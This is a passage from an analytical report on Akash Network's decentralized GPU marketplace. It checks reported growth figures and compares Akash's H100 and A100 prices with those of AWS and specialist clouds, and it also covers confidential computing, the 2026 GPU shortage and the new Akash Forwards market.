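In a report on the first quarter of 2026, Javed writes that Akash "crossed $5 million in all-time compute spend". Later, Javed describes the network as crossing "an all-time high of $5 million" in the first 90 days of the year. Crouton Digital (2026) misread this to mean that tenants had spent $5 million within those 90 days, which would be about 20 times Messari's figure for the quarter. The all-time figure is believable, because revenue for 2024, 2025 and early 2026 adds up to $4.79 million, and about $210,000 from earlier years would bring the total to $5 million.

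Javed also reported that tenants created 3.1 million deployments in 2025, 466% more than in 2024, and attributed the increase to AI agents that rent computing power for short tasks. But a deployment doesn't run anything until it leads to a lease, and new leases rose only 2.2%. There were about 25 deployments for every lease in 2025, compared with 4.5 the year before.

A spam attack in March 2025 may explain part of the gap. Javed mentions it elsewhere in the review as an example of the developers responding quickly, in this case by changing transaction costs. If the attackers flooded the network with deployments, they would have raised the deployment count without adding leases. But Javed doesn't say what they sent, and automated programs that request bids only to check prices would have the same effect. Either way, the 466% figure is a poor measure of use. The 128% rise in spending is better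 evidence of growth that year, even though Akash paid for part of it.

Akash Network's publicity for 2024 makes a similar mistake in saying that leases grew by 1,729% in a year. Binance's *Akash Network Reports Significant Growth in User Fees and Application Deployments* (2024) gives that percentage for fees and puts the growth in leases at 138%. Binance's version must be right, because a 138% rise in leases and a 688% rise in the average fee together produce roughly a 1,729% rise in total fees.

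### Next to the rest of the industry

Lim reported in February 2025 that Akash earned more in fees than any other blockchain project that rents out physical equipment. But it is tiny by the standards of the cloud industry. CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, had revenue of about $2.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 8,000 times as much as Akash.

The difference in hardware is just as large. CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of active power at the end of June 2026, according to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* (2026). Akash's 334 GPUs would need less than 0.7 megawatts at two kilowatts each, a high estimate, or about one two-thousandth of CoreWeave's power. They would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Colossus, xAI's Memphis cluster for training its Grok models, already had about 200,000 GPUs in 2025.

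## Is Akash cheaper than Amazon and the other large clouds?

Akash is cheaper than Amazon and the other large clouds for a single H100. In November 2026 Akash Network listed an average price of $2.73 an hour, about 60% less than the $6.88 AWS charges without a reservation. The saving is 47% compared with AWS's rate for short advance reservations, and some smaller clouds charge less than Akash. Akash's advertised savings of up to 85% are harder to support.

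### Three claims about three products

In 2020 Osuri promised computing at "up to 10x lower cost than the market", a saving of up to 90%. He was forecasting prices for general computing rather than GPUs, on a marketplace that had not yet opened.

The claim for 2025 is narrower. Javed wrote that running AI models on Akash cost 70% to 85% less than on AWS SageMaker, Amazon's managed service for building and running models. This referred to AkashML, a service launched that November, whose customers pay by the token (a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes) instead of renting a GPU. The only prices Javed gave were $15 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $2 to $4 for open models on AkashML. That is a saving of 73% to 87%, but it compares different models and does not include SageMaker.

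SageMaker rents out whole machines by the hour. Holori's *ml.p5.48xlarge* (2026) listed SageMaker's eight-H100 machine at $63.30 an hour in February 2026, or $7.91 per GPU. The price per token depends on how many tokens the machine produces in an hour. A customer with little traffic pays SageMaker for idle time and could easily save 85% with AkashML, but one who keeps the machine busy would save less, and perhaps nothing.

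In July 2026, *Fink Flags Compute Shortage That Decentralized Networks Are Racing to Fill* (Castro, 2026) repeated a broader claim from Akash's website that workloads on Akash typically cost 60% to 85% less than at hyperscalers. This one can be checked against hourly GPU prices. It holds only if tenants can get chips at the Akash price, hyperscaler customers actually pay the higher price, and the two services are similar. It also assumes that tenants would otherwise use a hyperscaler.

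### What Akash has charged

Ishan Dhanani, the Columbia student, paid $1.10 an hour for an A100 in 2023. The next dated prices come from Fierce Electronics' *Akash is an Airbnb for GPUs*, which recorded the listings on Akash's website on 1 April 2024:

| GPU | Price per hour | Number available |
|---|---|---|
| H100, PCIe | $1.58 | 49 |
| H100, SXM5 | $0.41 | up to 8 |
| A100 80 GB, PCIe | $0.82 | not given |
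| A100 80 GB, another offer | $1.46 | not given |

Osuri told the outlet that the provider and tenant split a 20% fee on top of the price. If they split it evenly, the tenant paid $1.74 for the $1.58 H100.

The $0.41 listing is odd because the SXM5 version of the H100 normally costs more than the PCIe version, which fits an ordinary server slot. The SXM5 version has faster memory and fast direct links to the other GPUs in its server. The listing most likely came from a single provider with a single server, since SXM5 cards usually come in eights. That provider may have made a mistake in its automatic price table or wanted to fill idle chips quickly. If it received one of the common fund's subsidies, it also had less need to charge tenants full price. The price could not have lasted, because at $0.41 an hour a $300,000 server with eight H100s would take more than ten years to pay for itself,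 even if it were never idle.

Prices are much higher now. On 25 November 2026, Akash Network listed an 80 GB A100 at $1.67 an hour, a 40 GB A100 at $0.84 and an H100 at $2.73. These are averages of recent bids, weighted by how many GPUs each provider offers. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide on Akash's own website, put H100 bids on 3 November at $2.04 to $3.16. MiningBoard, a site that tracks rental income for GPU owners, gave a similar H100 figure early that month, equivalent to $2.56.

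Bids are better evidence than a price list, because providers make them in response to orders. But an average bid doesn't show how many chips are available, and SemiAnalysis' reviewers could not rent an H100 on Akash at any price. Akash Network also directs tenants to a separate calculator for processors, memory and storage, so the full bill may be somewhat above $2.73, whereas AWS's price covers a whole machine.

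### What AWS charges

AWS has several prices for the same chip. The on-demand price, for customers who make no commitment, is $55.04 an hour for eight H100s, or $6.88 each, according to *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026), a September survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. In November, Rojas (2026), in *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000*, still put the eight-GPU machine at about $55 an hour.

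That price was far higher until June 2025, when AWS cut its on-demand rates by 44% for H100s, 33% for A100s and 25% for H200s (*Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025). The cut implies that an H100 had cost about $12.29 an hour. If AWS charged the same in April 2024, the $1.74 H100 on Akash was 86% cheaper, so a claim of 85% would have been fair at the time. For on-demand GPUs at least, the cut also contradicts Javed's statement that AWS raised prices in response to the 2025 shortage.

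AWS raised the price of its Capacity Blocks in 2026. These are reservations of one day to several weeks that customers pay for in advance, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. In January, the rate for a common eight-H200 machine rose from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported another rise from 1 July. By August, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the machine at $47.76 an hour, which was 38% more than at the start of the year. The hourly rate for an H100 was $5.19 in most US regions and $4.72 in London or Tokyo.

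Many customers may actually pay the Capacity Block rate. InfoQ (2026) quoted a user who said that on-demand GPU machines were rarely available, which let AWS "advertise one price (on-demand) while actually charging more". The complaint about availability is plausible, but for H100s the reserved rate is lower than the on-demand rate. Availability had not improved much by November. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was holding some capacity back for on-demand customers, but users still reported trouble getting it.

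Customers who commit for longer pay less. IntuitionLabs gives a three-year rate of $23.78 an hour for eight H100s, or $2.97 each. Spot machines, which AWS can take back at short notice, commonly cost 60% to 80% less than on-demand ones, according to Narahari. That would put an H100 at $1.38 to $2.75 an hour. But spot discounts can disappear in a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that early in 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for AWS spot machines with the newer B200. In August a guaranteed B200 cost $12.36.

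Akash's apparent saving depends on which AWS price is used. An undated promotional page from Akash Network advertises H100s at $1.33, 66% less than the $3.93 it lists for AWS. The AWS figure matches the Capacity Block rate of March 2025, which AWS still uses in a worked example. Both prices are out of date, and at the newer rates of $2.73 for Akash and $5.19 for AWS, the saving is 47%.

### One H100 for one hour

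The fairest comparison is between single SXM5 H100s rented in the United States without a long commitment. The average price is $2.73 an hour on Akash and $6.88 on AWS, a saving of $4.15, or 60%. The saving ranges from 54% at the highest Akash bid of 3 November to 70% at the lowest.

The table compares the Akash average with other prices for SXM-type H100s. The AWS reservation rate is from August 2026 and the other rivals' prices are from September.

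| Seller and terms | Price per GPU-hour | Akash's average, by comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, median listing | $2.00 | 37% higher | IntuitionLabs |
| CoreWeave, spot, sold in eights | $2.46 | 11% higher | IntuitionLabs |
| AWS, three-year commitment, sold in eights | $2.97 | 8% lower | IntuitionLabs |
| RunPod, on demand | $3.29 | 17% lower | IntuitionLabs |
| Crusoe, on demand | $3.90 | 30% lower | IntuitionLabs |
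| Lambda, on demand | $3.99 | 32% lower | IntuitionLabs |
| AWS, Capacity Block | $5.19 | 47% lower | AWS |
| CoreWeave, on demand, sold in eights | $6.16 | 56% lower | IntuitionLabs |
| AWS, on demand | $6.88 | 60% lower | IntuitionLabs |
| Google Cloud, on demand, sold in eights | $11.06 | 75% lower | Narahari |
| Azure, on demand, sold in eights | $12.29 | 78% lower | Narahari |

The average Akash bid is 60% to 78% lower than the large clouds' on-demand prices. A tenant would have to rent an H100 for $1.03, about half the lowest bid, to save 85% compared with AWS.

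The minimum purchase can matter more than the hourly rate. AWS now rents single H100s, but its Capacity Block price list has A100s and H200s only in machines with eight or more chips. At the A100 rate implied by the 2025 price cut, Dhanani's seven-hour job would have cost about $229 on an eight-chip AWS machine, with seven chips idle, compared with $7.70 on Akash. Seven hours on an H100 today would cost about $19 on Akash and $48 on AWS on demand. A Capacity Block would cost $125, because the customer would have to pay for a full day.

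Akash is also cheaper for data transfer. IntuitionLabs reports that AWS charges $0.09 per gigabyte for data sent out to the internet, after a small free allowance, while Akash charges nothing. A job that sends out 20 gigabytes an hour would add $1.80 an hour to the AWS bill.

The saving is smaller when a customer reserves older chips. The 80 GB A100 costs $2.21 in an AWS Capacity Block, so Akash's $1.67 is 25% lower.

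### Specialist clouds are the closer rivals

A small customer who finds AWS too expensive can also go to Lambda, RunPod or Crusoe, which specialize in renting GPUs at fixed prices. Moving from AWS to Lambda cuts the price of an H100 from $6.88 to $3.99. This is 70% of what the customer would save by moving to Akash, and the customer still deals with one company that runs its own hardware.

Akash is 32% cheaper than Lambda and 17% cheaper than RunPod, though RunPod is slightly cheaper for an 80 GB SXM A100, at $1.59 against Akash's $1.67. Vast.ai, the marketplace most like Akash, had a median price of $0.83 for an A100, half of what Akash providers were asking. Reliability and network quality vary among providers on both marketplaces. The competitors' prices are two to three months older than Akash's, and rents were rising, so small differences mean little.

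An Akash provider can close a lease at any time, although it loses income by doing so. Narahari's claim that Akash comes close to spot prices "without the interruption risk" is therefore too strong.

### What the lower price leaves out

Large training jobs, unlike jobs that need just one GPU, require fast links between machines as well as within them. AWS places the machines in a Capacity Block close together on a low-latency network, according to *Capacity Blocks for ML*. Akash Network offers InfiniBand, a fast type of network for linking servers, but only with reserved clusters, which it prices individually. The $2.73 rate doesn't include it. Lambda's prices give some idea of what InfiniBand might cost. Its InfiniBand clusters, which start at 16 GPUs, were $6.16 per GPU-hour, 54% more than its price for a single H100.

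Akash also offers contractual uptime guarantees only for custom-quoted clusters. Other tenants can see a provider's uptime record before accepting a bid, but this doesn't entitle them to compensation if the machine fails. Javed estimated that community volunteers called Vanguards handled 70% of the support requests on Discord, a chat service. Hyperscalers offer compliance certificates and a wide range of managed services, and Narahari acknowledged that these can justify their higher prices for regulated companies.

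Privacy is harder to protect when customers rent from strangers. Providers have physical access to their machines and can read a customer's data in memory, as Akash's developers acknowledged in *Trusted Execution Environment (TEE)*. Amazon's employees could in principle do the same, but customers trust Amazon because it has a reputation to lose.

In the second half of 2026, Akash introduced confidential computing to prevent providers from reading tenants' data. Osuri describes how it works in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*. The tenant adds one line to the deployment file, and only providers with suitable hardware can bid. The job then runs in its own small virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory. Data moving between the processor and the GPU is encrypted too.

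The tenant still needs proof that the protection is on. This proof comes from remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report that the tenant can check against known values. Akash's specification provides for attestation, but Osuri's demonstration didn't perform it, and the developers were still building tools to make it part of an ordinary deployment. Without attestation, a tenant has to trust the provider, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. Osuri acknowledged this and said attestation was mandatory for regulated uses.

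Akash's documentation calls the feature experimental, and Osuri warned that few providers supported it, so orders might get no bids. On H100s, the feature also limits transfers between the processor and the GPU to about 4 gigabytes a second. Filling the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory would take about 20 seconds, which slows loading a model more than running it. The direct links between H100s are not encrypted, so a model split across several of them sends unprotected data from one to another.

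Attestation could also confirm that a provider has the chips it advertises. Auditors currently check hardware by hand, which Akash's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* describes as "proving challenging at scale". The plan is for the chips to provide signed evidence of their identity.

### How the 2026 shortage changed the comparison

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis based these figures on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. It attributed the rise to demand from AI companies, particularly for coding agents and for image and video generation. On-demand GPUs of every type had sold out. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as newer chips arrived.

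Clouds usually keep their on-demand prices fixed for long periods, so in a shortage they run out of chips before they raise prices. Akash providers can change their bids at any time. This helps explain why Akash's H100 price has doubled from the advertised $1.33 while AWS's on-demand price has stayed at $6.88. The saving over AWS has fallen from 81% to 60%.

But customers who can't get a machine from AWS can't benefit from a low price there. For them, Akash's main attraction would be an available chip, as it was for Dhanani in 2023. But Akash's own supply shrank during the shortage too. Osuri told Castro that decentralized networks also lacked an "enterprise bridge", a way of packaging scattered chips into contracts large enough for big companies.

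### Akash Forwards

Overclock Labs announced Akash Forwards, a service for forward trading in AI compute, on 17 November 2026 in *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026). A forward contract sets a price now for something the seller will deliver later. Bacudo (2026), in *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity*, reported that a pilot for approved participants would start in the first quarter of 2027, with wider access expected in the second.

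Each contract will specify a grade of GPU, a region and a month of delivery. The chips include the H200, the RTX Pro 6000 and the B300, which will come in systems of eight. Daily open auctions will set the prices in US dollars. Sellers must deliver computing time rather than a cash payment based on the market price. Buyers can sell a contract before delivery starts. During the delivery month, Akash's validators will check every lease each hour. If a provider fails, the system will look for a replacement on the spot market.

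A replacement may be hard to find, especially for a system of eight B300s, which Akash offered only on request in November. A shortage would make replacements scarcer and providers' failures more damaging.

Cheng Wang, chief financial officer of Overclock Labs, argued that the new market would give buyers a public price to compare with their own deals, because existing deals are "almost all private". Wang has a product to promote, but SemiAnalysis also reports that buyers and sellers negotiate GPU rentals directly and rarely publish the terms. So the AWS prices in these comparisons are reliable for a small customer who pays the posted rate, but outsiders can't tell how much Akash would save a large company with a negotiated discount.
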